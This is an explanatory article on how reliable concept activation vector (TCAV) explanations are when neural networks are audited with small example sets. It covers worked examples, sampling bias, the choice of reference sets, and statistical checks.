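# How reliable concept-based explanations are when a neural network is audited with few examples

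## What a concept-based explanation measures

A concept-based explanation measures how a neural network's output responds to an idea that people can name, such as stripes, the colour red, or a ruler lying beside a mole. The usual method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An analyst collects a few dozen pictures that show the concept, uses them to find a matching direction in the network's activations, and checks whether a small step in that direction raises the output for a class such as "zebra". A different set of pictures would give a somewhat different direction, and possibly a different answer.

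How much that matters depends on what people use the answer for. They often use it in an audit, in which someone examines a finished model against a stated question and must report the result to somebody else. The developer may commission an audit before release, a hospital may want one before it buys, and a public authority may order one. Medical audits often look for shortcuts, which are features that accompanied the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. Skin-cancer models, for example, can rely on skin markings or band-aids rather than on the lesion, and Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that models should be checked for such reliance before use. TCAV suits audits because it needs neither retraining nor the original training data. It does need access to the network's internal numbers, which an outsider who can only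 submit pictures and read off answers does not have.

### Layers, activations and linear classifiers

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result, and outputs a new list. This new list is the input's activation at that layer, and d is its length. In image networks d can be very large. For example, a layer with 28 × 28 positions and 512 numbers at each position gives an activation of 401,408 numbers when flattened into a single list. The last layer produces one number per class, called the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer.

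An activation of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. Kim and colleagues assume that a concept such as "stripes" corresponds to a direction in this space, even though none of the dimensions is labeled with a concept. Activations of striped things should then lie further along that direction than those of other things.

The concept's direction comes from a linear classifier. For an activation a, the classifier computes w · a + b, where w is a list of d weights, b is a single number, and the dot product w · a multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If the total is positive, the answer is yes. The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Drawn as an arrow, w is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the "yes" side, and is called the boundary's normal.

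### From striped pictures to a score

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes affect a network's zebra output. She collects a concept set of M pictures of striped things and a reference set of N pictures, usually drawn at random. "Striped" need not be one of the network's classes or training labels.

The concept set takes much more work to assemble than the reference set. Someone has to check whether each candidate shows the concept, and in medicine that person may have to be a specialist. Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept, from an image search engine, when they studied the class "dumbbell". According to Wenkmann and Garreau's *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), Broden, a widely used library of labelled visual concepts, has about 50 examples per concept on average. Rane and colleagues point out that biomedical researchers often have concept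 labels for only a few hundred samples in total. Reference pictures need no labels, so an analyst can take as many as she likes from any large collection.

She runs both sets through the network, records every activation at one chosen layer, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier seldom separates them perfectly. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives 80–95% as the typical accuracy. The concept activation vector (CAV), written v, is the normal to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples and scaled to length 1.

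Now a third collection comes in: pictures of actual zebras. Write f(x) for the activation of a picture x at the chosen layer, and h for everything the network does after that layer to arrive at the zebra logit. The sensitivity score of x is the rate at which the logit changes when the activation moves along the CAV:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h is a list of d slopes, one for each number in the activation. Standard software computes it in a single backward pass through the network. S(x) is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for this picture, and negative if the step would lower it.

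The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity score. With X for the set of zebra pictures,

TCAV = (number of x in X with S(x) > 0) / (number of x in X)

The score lies between 0 and 1. It depends only on the signs, though Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a score could also take the sizes into account.

### A case with three zebras

For example, in a layer with d = 2, three striped pictures might have the activations (5, 4), (4, 6) and (6, 3), and three reference pictures (1, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 0). A linear support vector machine, which leaves the widest possible gap between the groups, puts the boundary at 4a₁ + 3a₂ = 19.5. The left-hand side equals 32, 34 and 33 for the striped pictures and 7, 6 and 4 for the reference pictures, so the boundary separates the two groups. Dividing the normal, (4, 3), by its length, 5, gives the CAV v = (0.8, 0.6).

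Suppose the rest of the network computes the zebra logit as h(a) = 20 + a₁a₂ − a₂². The gradient is then (a₂, a₁ − 2a₂), and three zebra pictures give the following values.

| Zebra picture | Activation | Gradient | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 3) | (3, −1) | 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8 |
| B | (4, 5) | (5, −6) | 5 × 0.8 − 6 × 0.6 = 0.4 |
| C | (2, 5) | (5, −8) | 5 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.6 = −0.8 |

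Two of the three scores are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3, or about 0.67. Picture A's score can be checked directly. A step of length 0.1 along the CAV moves the picture's activation to (5.08, 3.06) and raises its logit from 26 to about 26.18, a rate of 1.8, which matches the score.

Picture B counts as much as picture A towards the TCAV score, although its sensitivity is less than a quarter as large. If the CAV turned just three degrees towards the second axis, B's sensitivity would change sign and the score would drop to 1/3.

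### Why 0.5 counts as neutral

Analysts usually read a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence of the concept on the class, a score near 0 as a mostly negative one, and a score near 0.5 as no consistent influence either way, as *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) explains. If an analyst picks a direction at random, with no concept in mind, the opposite direction is equally likely to come up, and reversing a direction reverses the sign of every sensitivity score. Each zebra picture therefore has an even chance of a positive sign, and the expected score is 0.5. For this reason, Kim and colleagues repeat the analysis with fresh reference sets and use a t-test to compare the scores with 0.5.

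This argument is about the average over many random directions. A single one may score far from 0.5, and at some layers it must. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that if only a linear map (plus a constant) lies between the layer and the logit, the gradient is the same for every input, so the TCAV score must be exactly 0 or 1. If the logit in the worked case were 3a₁ − 2a₂, all three zebras would have a sensitivity of 1.2 and the class would score 1. The condition usually holds at the average-pooling layer near the end of common image networks such as ResNet and Inception. At such a layer, a meaningless random direction scores 1 half the time.

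A second problem is that the score counts a sensitivity of exactly zero with the negative ones, as Schnoor and colleagues note. A concept with no effect on any input would therefore score 0, the same as a concept that lowers the network's output for the class on every input. A score of 0.5 can also come from a concept that strongly raises the output for half of the zebra pictures and strongly lowers it for the other half, so an auditor should check the individual sensitivity scores before reporting 0.5 as "no influence".

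### The difference from a heat map

Heat maps over pixels, also called saliency maps, are the more familiar way to explain an image classifier. Many of them use the slope of the logit with respect to each pixel, whereas TCAV uses its slope along a concept direction inside the network. A saliency map shows which parts of an image the output is sensitive to, but the viewer has to work out what about those parts matters. Each map also covers only one image, so anyone who wants a conclusion about zebras in general has to look through many maps.

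Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from saliency maps what a network relied on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. To learn whether a network relied on the caption or on the rest of the picture, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. Then they showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption had been. People got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. TCAV scores closely tracked the results of the accuracy test. But the 50 people were not asked to interpret TCAV scores, so the experiment is better evidence against saliency maps than for TCAV.

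A score for a whole class gives a specialist something definite to disagree with. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, Kim and colleagues found a fairly high TCAV score at grade 1 for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight at grade 1.

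### Readable is not the same as used

In the worked case, the three zebras have values of 29, 31 and 23, all above the threshold of 19.5, so the classifier labels them all "striped". Yet for picture C, a step towards more stripes lowers the zebra logit. Whether the layer represents the concept is a separate question from whether the network's prediction uses it, and both Nicolson and colleagues and Schnoor and colleagues make this distinction.

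The linear classifier's accuracy on held-out examples helps answer the first question. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, accuracy was high at every layer for colours, but for objects and people it rose towards the later layers. A classifier trained on activations for this purpose is called a probe. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that because the analyst trains the probe after the network and separately from it, high accuracy cannot show that the property contributes to the network's predictions. Probes can even extract a good deal of information from networks with random weights.

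Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that a probe can accurately read a concept from activations that don't affect the network's answer, and read it poorly from activations that do. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and keeps an activation for each, to count simple shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from a picture with a different count didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, although the probe was much less accurate. The study tested only one network on artificial images, though the pattern held over 20 pairs of pictures.

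The result is less clear-cut for a language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads truth or falsehood from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke those activations down into thousands of features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Over five repeats, removing 23 features that both the probe and the model relied on changed 10.5% of the answers, compared with 5.9% for 23 that only the probe relied on and 1.0% for 23 random ones. The probe-only features therefore still affected the model's answers, about half as much as the shared ones.

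TCAV goes beyond a probe because it takes the derivative of the network's output, and Schnoor and colleagues treat the resulting sensitivity score as showing whether the network uses a concept. This somewhat overstates what the score shows. Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer network on pictures without a certain microscope artifact, then audited it with pictures into which they had inserted the artifact, increasingly often alongside melanoma. The network could not have learned to use an artifact that was absent from its training pictures, yet the probe's score for it rose to as much as 12% of the total over eighteen artifacts and diagnoses, and the scores from two kinds of CAV stayed high.

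Rane and colleagues blame the correlation between the artifact and melanoma in the audit pictures. If most pictures with the artifact also show melanoma, a direction fitted to them will point partly towards melanoma, and a step along it can raise the melanoma logit even if the artifact contributes nothing. The sensitivity score measures the network's response to a direction, so it measures sensitivity to the concept only as far as that direction represents the concept.

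## Choosing the concept and reference examples

In Rane and colleagues' experiment, the problem began with the choice of pictures, before anyone had fitted a direction. At that stage, an auditor decides what counts as the concept, where the examples come from, who labels them, what to contrast them with, and which ones to keep back for checking. A reader cannot reconstruct these decisions from the final score alone.

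### A definition that someone else could apply

Kim and colleagues let the examples define the concept. For "curly", they suggest a set of pictures of hairstyles and textures. That is convenient for exploring a model, but an auditor also needs a written definition. Without one, nobody could collect a second set for the same concept and check whether the result holds. The word "striped", for example, leaves open whether pinstriped suits, barcodes and tabby cats count. For skin images, Nicolson and colleagues gave definitions that would lead two people to sort the same pictures in nearly the same way. They defined "dark corners" as a circular aperture that leaves the corners of the picture black, and "dark borders" as blacked-out rectangles.

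A concept can also be defined by a measurement. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) represented "red" by the 100 pictures with the strongest red channel among those kept out of training. Anyone can repeat that selection, but it does not control which objects are in the pictures. The 100 reddest pictures in a general collection may well include fire engines, which is a problem if "fire engine" is the class being audited. Pictures of the audited class should be left out of the concept set, or the direction will point partly towards the class itself.

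Published concept sets are small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from a search engine, which is at the low end, and Wenkmann and Garreau put the average for Broden at about 50. Nicolson and colleagues used 70 per concept for skin lesions, and Pfau and colleagues used 100 to 300. Broden combines four older datasets and covers more than 1,190 concepts, but very unevenly. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) searched Broden for objects with at least 150 pictures each, 50 for fitting and 100 for testing, and required the object to fill at least 1% of the picture. 148 concepts met these requirements.

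Somebody also has to check that the labels are correct. The only label on a picture from a search engine is the query that found it. Even when a careful layperson can label the pictures, as with rulers, two people should label them independently, and the auditor should record how often they disagreed and what happened to the disputed pictures.

### How a small set carries accidents

Suppose an auditor collects 20 striped pictures and all of them happen to show animals. A simple kind of CAV, the difference of means, makes the consequences easy to calculate. It is the average activation of the concept set minus the average activation of the reference set. Suppose further that stripes add a fixed vector s to a picture's activation, and that the presence of an animal adds a fixed vector a. If everything else is equal between the two sets, then

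CAV ∝ (stripes in concept set − stripes in reference set) · s + (animals in concept set − animals in reference set) · a

where each bracket holds a difference between two shares. With 20 striped animals, and random references of which none is striped and one in ten shows an animal, this gives 1.0 · s + 0.9 · a. The direction contains almost as much "animal" as "striped". If s and a are perpendicular and equally long, the CAV lies 42 degrees away from stripes. With ten animals among the 20 pictures the angle would be 22 degrees, and with two it would be zero.

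Collecting more pictures from the same source does not correct the direction. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difference of means is on average exactly the difference between the two populations' means, and that its scatter shrinks as the sets grow. Two thousand striped animals would therefore give a very precise estimate of a direction that is still 42 degrees off. A fitted classifier, unlike the difference of means, can learn to disregard animals, but only if the sets contain counterexamples, such as striped shirts in the concept set and plain horses in the reference set.

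Even a perfectly fair source can produce a lopsided sample by chance. If 30% of all striped things are outdoors, a random sample of 20 will usually contain between 10% and 50% outdoor pictures, and a sample of 100 between 21% and 39%. With 50 independent attributes, each having a 5% chance of falling outside its usual range, the chance that at least one does is 92%. An auditor with a few dozen examples should therefore assume that her set is lopsided in some way, and look for the imbalances that matter to the class.

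Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much this problem affects real example sets. For each of 148 objects, they fitted a CAV in a ResNet-50 network, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then fitted a second CAV to 50 pictures without the object that the classifier had wrongly accepted, treating these as examples of the object. The second CAV's classifier still sorted new pictures correctly 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing. The cosine similarity of the two CAVs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.62. The CAVs for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

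Much of the false information came from backgrounds. The CAV for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" to the upper corners of the picture, where the sky usually is. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with unrelated ones, the accuracy of the ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%. Some of that fall probably comes from the cut-and-paste pictures, because even classifiers fitted with outlines of the objects, which should rely much less on backgrounds, reached only about 60% on them. Still, an auditor who had seen only the 83% could not have known that the classifiers relied on backgrounds.

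### Random or matched references

The reference set and the concept set matter equally in the formula above. Random references suit a general question, such as whether the network responds to stripes, but they don't control for other differences between the concept pictures and images in general, such as the animals in them.

The reference examples may also contain the concept. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the pictures in Pascal, one of the datasets inside Broden. This does limited harm when the concept vector is a difference of means, because a few dogs among the references shorten the vector without changing its direction. But the scatter stays roughly the same, so it grows relative to the vector's length. In medicine, where a skin structure might appear in 40% of the lesions on file, the vector would lose 40% of its length and the relative scatter would grow by about two thirds.

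Matched references differ from the concept set only in lacking the concept. For every striped animal the auditor adds a plain animal, and for every striped shirt a plain shirt. Both sets then have the same share of animals, so the second term of the formula is zero. Matching works only for the attributes she thought of. The closest possible match is the same picture with and without the concept. Pfau and colleagues built such pairs to test their method, for instance by changing the contrast of tissue images by a nearly invisible 3%. An auditor can fit a CAV to such pairs if someone can add or remove the concept convincingly, which is easy for contrast but much harder for an irregular blood vessel.

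Other concepts can also serve as references. Kim and colleagues contrast stripes with dots and mesh, and call the result a relative CAV. Pfau and colleagues contrast each concept with all the others in their study. This removes whatever textured pictures have in common, but it also makes the direction depend on the reference concepts. If half of the references are dotted and half meshed, the difference of means becomes s − 0.5 · (dots) − 0.5 · (mesh). If the three vectors are perpendicular and equally long, this difference lies 35 degrees away from pure stripes. A step along it means more stripes, fewer dots and less mesh. The score then measures the network's response to stripes relative to dots and mesh, which is reasonable as long as the finding is worded that way.

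A reference set that several concepts share can also make their CAVs look alike. In Nicolson and colleagues' skin-lesion network, replacing random reference pictures with ones that specialists had labelled as lacking the concept raised the classifiers' accuracy from 50–65% to 60–75%. However, CAVs with opposite meanings often became each other's closest neighbours. Each CAV is its concept's average minus the same reference average, so anything unusual about the references affects every CAV.

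Using both random and matched references is best. If stripes matter with random references but not with references matched for animals, the first result was at least partly about animals.

### The same network, explained with another dataset

An auditor who takes her examples from an existing dataset also inherits that dataset's quirks. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by explaining the same network twice, using a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They took examples for the first explanation from ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and for the second from Pascal (10,103 pictures), both part of Broden. They fitted CAVs for 32 concepts, each present in more than 1% of the pictures, at the last layer before the logits.

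The classifiers for both sets of CAVs performed well, ranking a random picture with the concept above a random one without it 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.09, so they were about 85 degrees apart. Among the five randomly chosen concepts that the paper shows, "ceiling" had the highest similarity, at 0.27. The CAVs for "bag" (0.01) and "rock" (−0.02) were no more similar than two random directions.

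Such a gap between CAVs would be serious for an audit at this layer. Only a linear map follows the layer, so every TCAV score there is 0 or 1, as Aslam and colleagues proved. If the gradient of a class had no particular relation to either CAV, two CAVs 85 degrees apart would agree on the score only 53% of the time. Agreement may well be higher with real gradients, since both CAVs separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the CAVs' directions, not their TCAV scores. They also fitted only one CAV per concept and dataset, so an unknown part of the gap is ordinary variation between samples.

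The rest may come from differences between the pictures in the two datasets. Dogs are far rarer in ADE20k (0.5%) than in Pascal. Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. Two other explanation methods were just as sensitive to the choice of dataset. One labels single neurons with concepts, and it gave about half of 123 neurons very different labels with the two datasets. The other explains a class as a weighted sum of concepts. For hockey arenas, its top concepts were grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal.

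Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing examples that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they reset the network's last layer and retrained it on the example dataset to reproduce the network's original answers. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those answers on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so neither dataset covers everything the network learned, and Pascal is the worse choice. A bird classifier tested the same way on pictures like its training data reached 89.3%. The check needs thousands of pictures, so it can help choose a library but not judge a set of 50 examples.

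Later work suggests that a well-matched library is not enough. Nicolson and colleagues found that changing the reference set alone can alter what a CAV means, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that CAVs relied on image backgrounds even when all the examples came from Broden.

### Which concepts, and how many

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network first recognises beds and then infers the bedroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether such concepts are easier to learn than the classes they explain. They fitted linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on activations from a network trained on general photographs, and compared their scores with the scene network's scores on its own classes. They used normalised average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept rank above the others and which corrects for how rare each concept is. The median was 7.6% for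 the concepts and 37.5% for the classes. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five main concepts in its explanation all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop, bathtub and screen door.

They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This rule seems too strict. The comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier, in some cases with little more than ten positive examples. A concept can also look hard to learn simply because it is rare in the library. Still, concepts that are hard to learn are a real concern. If the layer barely represents screen doors, a CAV named "screen door" probably gets its accuracy from something else, such as tiles. Shortcuts such as rulers and dark corners are often visually simple, so the rule will exclude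 few concepts for an auditor who looks for them.

The same paper reports a study of how many concepts people can handle. The 125 participants, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs and ticked the concepts present from a list. An explanation turned the ticks into a score for each of four scene classes, and the participants guessed which class the network had chosen. One group saw ten example pictures per class and no concepts.

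| Explanation | Concepts present that people found | Median time per picture | Accuracy in predicting the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Eight concepts is a better target for an audit report than 32, the upper limit that Ramaswamy and colleagues derive from their study. They base that limit more on participants' preferences than on their performance. When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64. But they were already worse at recognizing concepts with 16 than with 8, and nobody did the recognition task with more than 32. The explanations in the study were also weighted sums, which are harder to read than a list of TCAV scores.

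In the table, untrained labellers given a list of 32 concepts missed 43% of those that were in the picture. If an auditor builds a reference set from pictures in which such labellers marked a concept as "absent", many of those pictures will contain it. Asking labellers about one concept at a time is slower but safer.

### Ways to stretch a small set

When a specialist can find only 30 good examples, the easiest way for the auditor to get more is augmentation, which means adding flipped, cropped or recoloured copies. Flipping balances left and right, but if 20 striped examples all show animals, their mirror images do too, so the set still doesn't separate stripes from animals. The copies also aren't independent examples, and counting them as such makes the concept direction look more stable than it is.

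Augmentation is most useful when it varies the incidental features that affect the CAV most. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues altered test pictures in several ways and measured how far the resulting change in activation lay along the CAV, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.011 for horizontal flips, 0.018 for removing colour and 0.062 for swapping the background. Flipping therefore addresses the smallest of these errors and swapping backgrounds the largest, although swapping requires an outline of the object. Nicolson and colleagues added flipped copies for concepts such as dark borders, which improved the classifiers' accuracy but hardly changed the CAV's bias towards one side of the picture. An augmentation can also destroy the concept, as removing colour does for "red". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also point out that an augmentation used to fit a CAV is no longer useful for testing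 it.

Generated and edited pictures can supply what a collection lacks, such as striped teapots, or the same mole with and without a ruler. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using generative models to make such pairs. But artificial pictures have features of their own. If the concept pictures are generated and the references are photographs, "generated" separates the two sets perfectly, just as "animal" did before. Crude editing also gives implausible results. Pfau and colleagues criticize an earlier approach for producing pictures such as a backpack floating on a bamboo forest, and for their own test set they changed the texture of clothes instead. An auditor can reduce artificial differences between the sets by processing both in the same way, for example by pasting a ruler into half of the pictures and a plain strip of the same size into the other half. She must also spread the rulers evenly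 over the diagnoses to avoid the correlation that produced the high scores in Rane and colleagues' experiment.

Directions derived from text need no example pictures. A vision-language model learns from captioned pictures to place matching pictures and texts close together in one activation space. The phrase "a striped object" therefore has a position in that space, and subtracting the position of "an object" gives a direction for stripes. That direction belongs to the vision-language model, not the network under audit, so the auditor needs a map between the two models' activation spaces. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite Moayeri and colleagues (2023), who found that a linear map between models often suffices.

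Deriving the concept direction from text avoids the sampling error of 20 example pictures but introduces two other errors. First, the words may mean something different to the caption writers than to the auditor, which is likely for clinical terms, and captions have their own biases, such as mentioning stripes mostly when there is a zebra. Second, the map between the text embeddings and the network's activations is only approximate, and whatever it loses is missing from the direction. A text direction uses no concept example pictures, so its CAV variance over redraws of them is zero, which does not show that it is stable. To measure its stability, an auditor has to rephrase the text and refit the map with other pictures.

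None of these methods replaces real examples for checking, so it is sensible to reserve the real examples for that and use manufactured ones for fitting if necessary.

### Examples held back for checking

When there are only 50 concept examples, holding some back for testing noticeably shrinks the training set. If the auditor reserves ten concept examples and ten references, a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% could easily score anywhere from 62% to 98% on them. With the 100 of each that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used, the range is about 74% to 86%. A small test set can still reveal a failure, but it cannot rank two CAVs whose accuracies differ by a few points.

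At least some of the held-back examples should come from a second source and lack features that the original examples probably share by accident. If the concept is "striped" and both sets contain only striped animals, a direction that means "animal" will pass the test. Adding striped fabrics and awnings to the held-back set would help catch this error. All pictures of the same patient should go on the same side of the split, as should all copies of the same photograph.

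Kim and colleagues also suggest a quick inspection, in which new pictures are sorted by their similarity to the CAV and the top of the list is checked. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. If a "striped" CAV ranks plain horses near the top, it is clearly flawed. A list with no obvious errors is weaker evidence that the CAV is sound, since Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this kind of inspection less effective at exposing false cues than maps of which parts of a picture the CAV responds to.

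### A data sheet for the examples

Schnoor and colleagues warned in 2025 that a CAV can depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary choice of references. Whoever picks the examples can therefore influence the result, so the audited firm should not pick them alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues ask developers of explanation methods to publish checks like theirs and a fact sheet of the kind Sokol and Flach proposed in 2020. For a single audit, one page is enough. The auditor should complete it before she computes any score, so that nobody can quietly change the pictures after seeing an unwelcome result. The right-hand column shows the page completed for an invented audit of a melanoma classifier.

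| Entry | What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Class, concept and network version | Does a ruler raise the melanoma logit in version 2.1? |
| Definition | What counts, what does not, borderline cases | Any visible part of a measuring scale; pen marks do not count |
| Source | Where the pictures come from, the selection rule, and how they differ from the training data | Two hospitals; every ruler picture from 2024; the training data came from five hospitals |
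| Labels | Who labelled, how often they disagreed, what happened to disputed pictures | Two nurses; 4 disagreements in 104 pictures; all 4 left out |
| Concept set | M, and the number of separate patients or scenes | 60 pictures from 60 patients |
| Reference sets | N, type, and estimated share that shows the concept | 600 random (about 8% with rulers); 60 matched (none) |
| Known accidents | Share of each suspect attribute in every set | Melanoma: 35% of concept set, 12% of random set, 35% of matched set |
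| Manufactured examples | Method, number, and whether both sets went through it | Flipped copies in all sets, not counted in M or N |
| Held back | Number, source, and what makes them different | 40 with rulers and 40 without, all from the second hospital |
| Choice and changes | Who chose, on what date, and every later removal with its reason | Auditor and an outside dermatologist, 3 March; no removals |

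## Fitting the concept direction from a small set

After choosing her examples, an auditor has to choose a method for turning their activations into a direction. Different methods can give noticeably different CAVs from the same examples. She can't judge a CAV by how well it separates those examples, because in a large layer a linear classifier can separate any few dozen examples perfectly.

### Logistic regression and the support vector machine

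Most CAVs come from one of two linear classifiers. Give every example a label t, which is +1 in the concept set and −1 in the reference set. Penalised logistic regression looks for the weights w and the number b that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−t(w · a + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum runs over all M + N examples. Each term is close to zero when its example lies well on the correct side of the boundary, and grows as the example lies further on the wrong side. The second part is the penalty, where ‖w‖ is the length of w and λ is a positive number the analyst chooses.

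A linear support vector machine (SVM) keeps the penalty but replaces each logarithm with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t(w · a + b)). This loss is zero for any example far enough on the correct side of the boundary, so only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side affect the result. Wenkmann and Garreau note that the original TCAV software fits an SVM by default and also offers logistic regression. Both methods improve w step by step. One pass over 100 examples at a layer with 401,408 numbers takes about 40 million multiplications, and the total time grows in proportion to N.

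The penalty matters a great deal with small sets. If some plane separates the examples, doubling w and b lowers every term of the sum, so without a penalty w would grow without limit. With a very large λ, logistic regression gives the same direction as the difference of means. As λ approaches zero, the direction approaches that of the SVM with the widest gap. Two analysts who both report "logistic regression" may have fitted quite different directions. Using the software's default λ doesn't solve this, because if one layer's activations are ten times as large as another's, the same λ is in effect a hundred times weaker there. In an experiment on income data, Wenkmann and Garreau found that stronger penalties gave steadier CAVs.

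Soni and colleagues made an early attempt to stabilize the fitted direction in 2020. Wenkmann and Garreau report that Soni's method, adversarial CAV, applies small perturbations to the concept examples, chosen to mislead the classifier, and that a second variant also makes the concept and non-concept directions more nearly perpendicular. For a linear classifier, the worst change of length ε to an activation lowers t(w · a + b) by ε‖w‖, so training against such changes works much like a stronger penalty on large weights.

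### The difference of means and FastCAV

The difference of means subtracts the average reference activation from the average concept activation. It needs no classifier, only one pass over the activations, and there is no λ to choose. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) reverses the classifier's task by predicting the activation from the label. It fits a straight line by least squares for each of the d entries, and the d slopes form the pattern-CAV. When the labels are binary, this vector points in exactly the same direction as the difference of means.

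Wenkmann and Garreau treat FastCAV (Schmalwasser et al., 2025) as a difference of means and cite an average speed-up of 46.4 times over fitting a classifier. Speed hardly matters for a single CAV, but an auditor who studies 8 concepts at 3 layers and refits each CAV 500 times needs 12,000 fits. If each classifier fit took one second, all of them would take three hours and twenty minutes, compared with about four minutes for FastCAV. Running the pictures through the network takes the same time with either method.

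The SVM and the difference of means also depend on different pictures. In the worked case with three zebras, only two of the six examples determine the SVM's direction, the striped picture at (5, 4) and the reference picture at (1, 1). Removing the striped picture at (6, 3) leaves the SVM's direction unchanged but turns the difference of means by about nine degrees, which makes zebra B's sensitivity negative and lowers the TCAV score from 2/3 to 1/3. Removing the picture at (5, 4) instead turns the SVM's direction by three degrees and the difference of means by one. Each concept picture has a weight of 1/M in the mean, so an unusual picture shifts the difference of means far more at M = 10 than at M = 100. Before relying on a difference of means, the auditor should look at the pictures whose activations are furthest from the average.

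### Why perfect training accuracy means nothing

Suppose the auditor has 20 concept examples and 20 references at a layer with d = 2,048. To reproduce every label exactly, a linear classifier must satisfy 40 equations of the form w · a + b = t. There are 2,049 unknowns, the 2,048 weights and b, so the equations have infinitely many solutions if the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line.

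A plane can separate the 40 pictures under any of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) ways of labelling them, even if the auditor assigns the labels by coin toss. Collecting more examples removes the problem only slowly. A theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 shows that, in d dimensions, a plane can separate every labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position, and half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) points, which is 4,098 here. If a classifier gets some of its 40 training examples wrong, it is because the penalty or an early stop kept it from fitting them, not because the layer lacks the concept.

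### Held-out accuracy and shuffled labels

Testing whether the classifier also works on new pictures requires examples that were not used to fit it. If it gets 9 out of 10 of these right, the exact 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 56% to 99.7%, so it could be barely better than guessing or almost perfect. With 27 out of 30 right, the interval is 73% to 98%, and with 90 out of 100 it is 82% to 95%.

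Cross-validation lets the auditor test the classifier on every example and still use all of them for the final fit. She splits the examples into ten groups, fits the classifier on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each group has been the test group once. With 30 concept examples and 30 references, she gets 60 test results. The ten fits share most of their examples, though, so an interval that treats the 60 results as independent will usually be too narrow.

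Raw accuracy is also misleading when the references far outnumber the concept examples. With 30 concept examples and 600 references, a classifier that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time. Averaging its accuracy on the concept examples with its accuracy on the references gives 50%, the same as random guessing.

A control with shuffled labels shows how accurate the procedure is when the labels are unrelated to the examples. The auditor pools her examples, assigns the M concept labels at random, and then refits and tests as before, including any search for a good λ. All pictures of one patient should get the same label. She repeats this 999 times. If 12 of the shuffled runs match or exceed the real held-out accuracy, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 1.3%. On the training examples, the shuffled classifiers will often score 100%, as the real one does.

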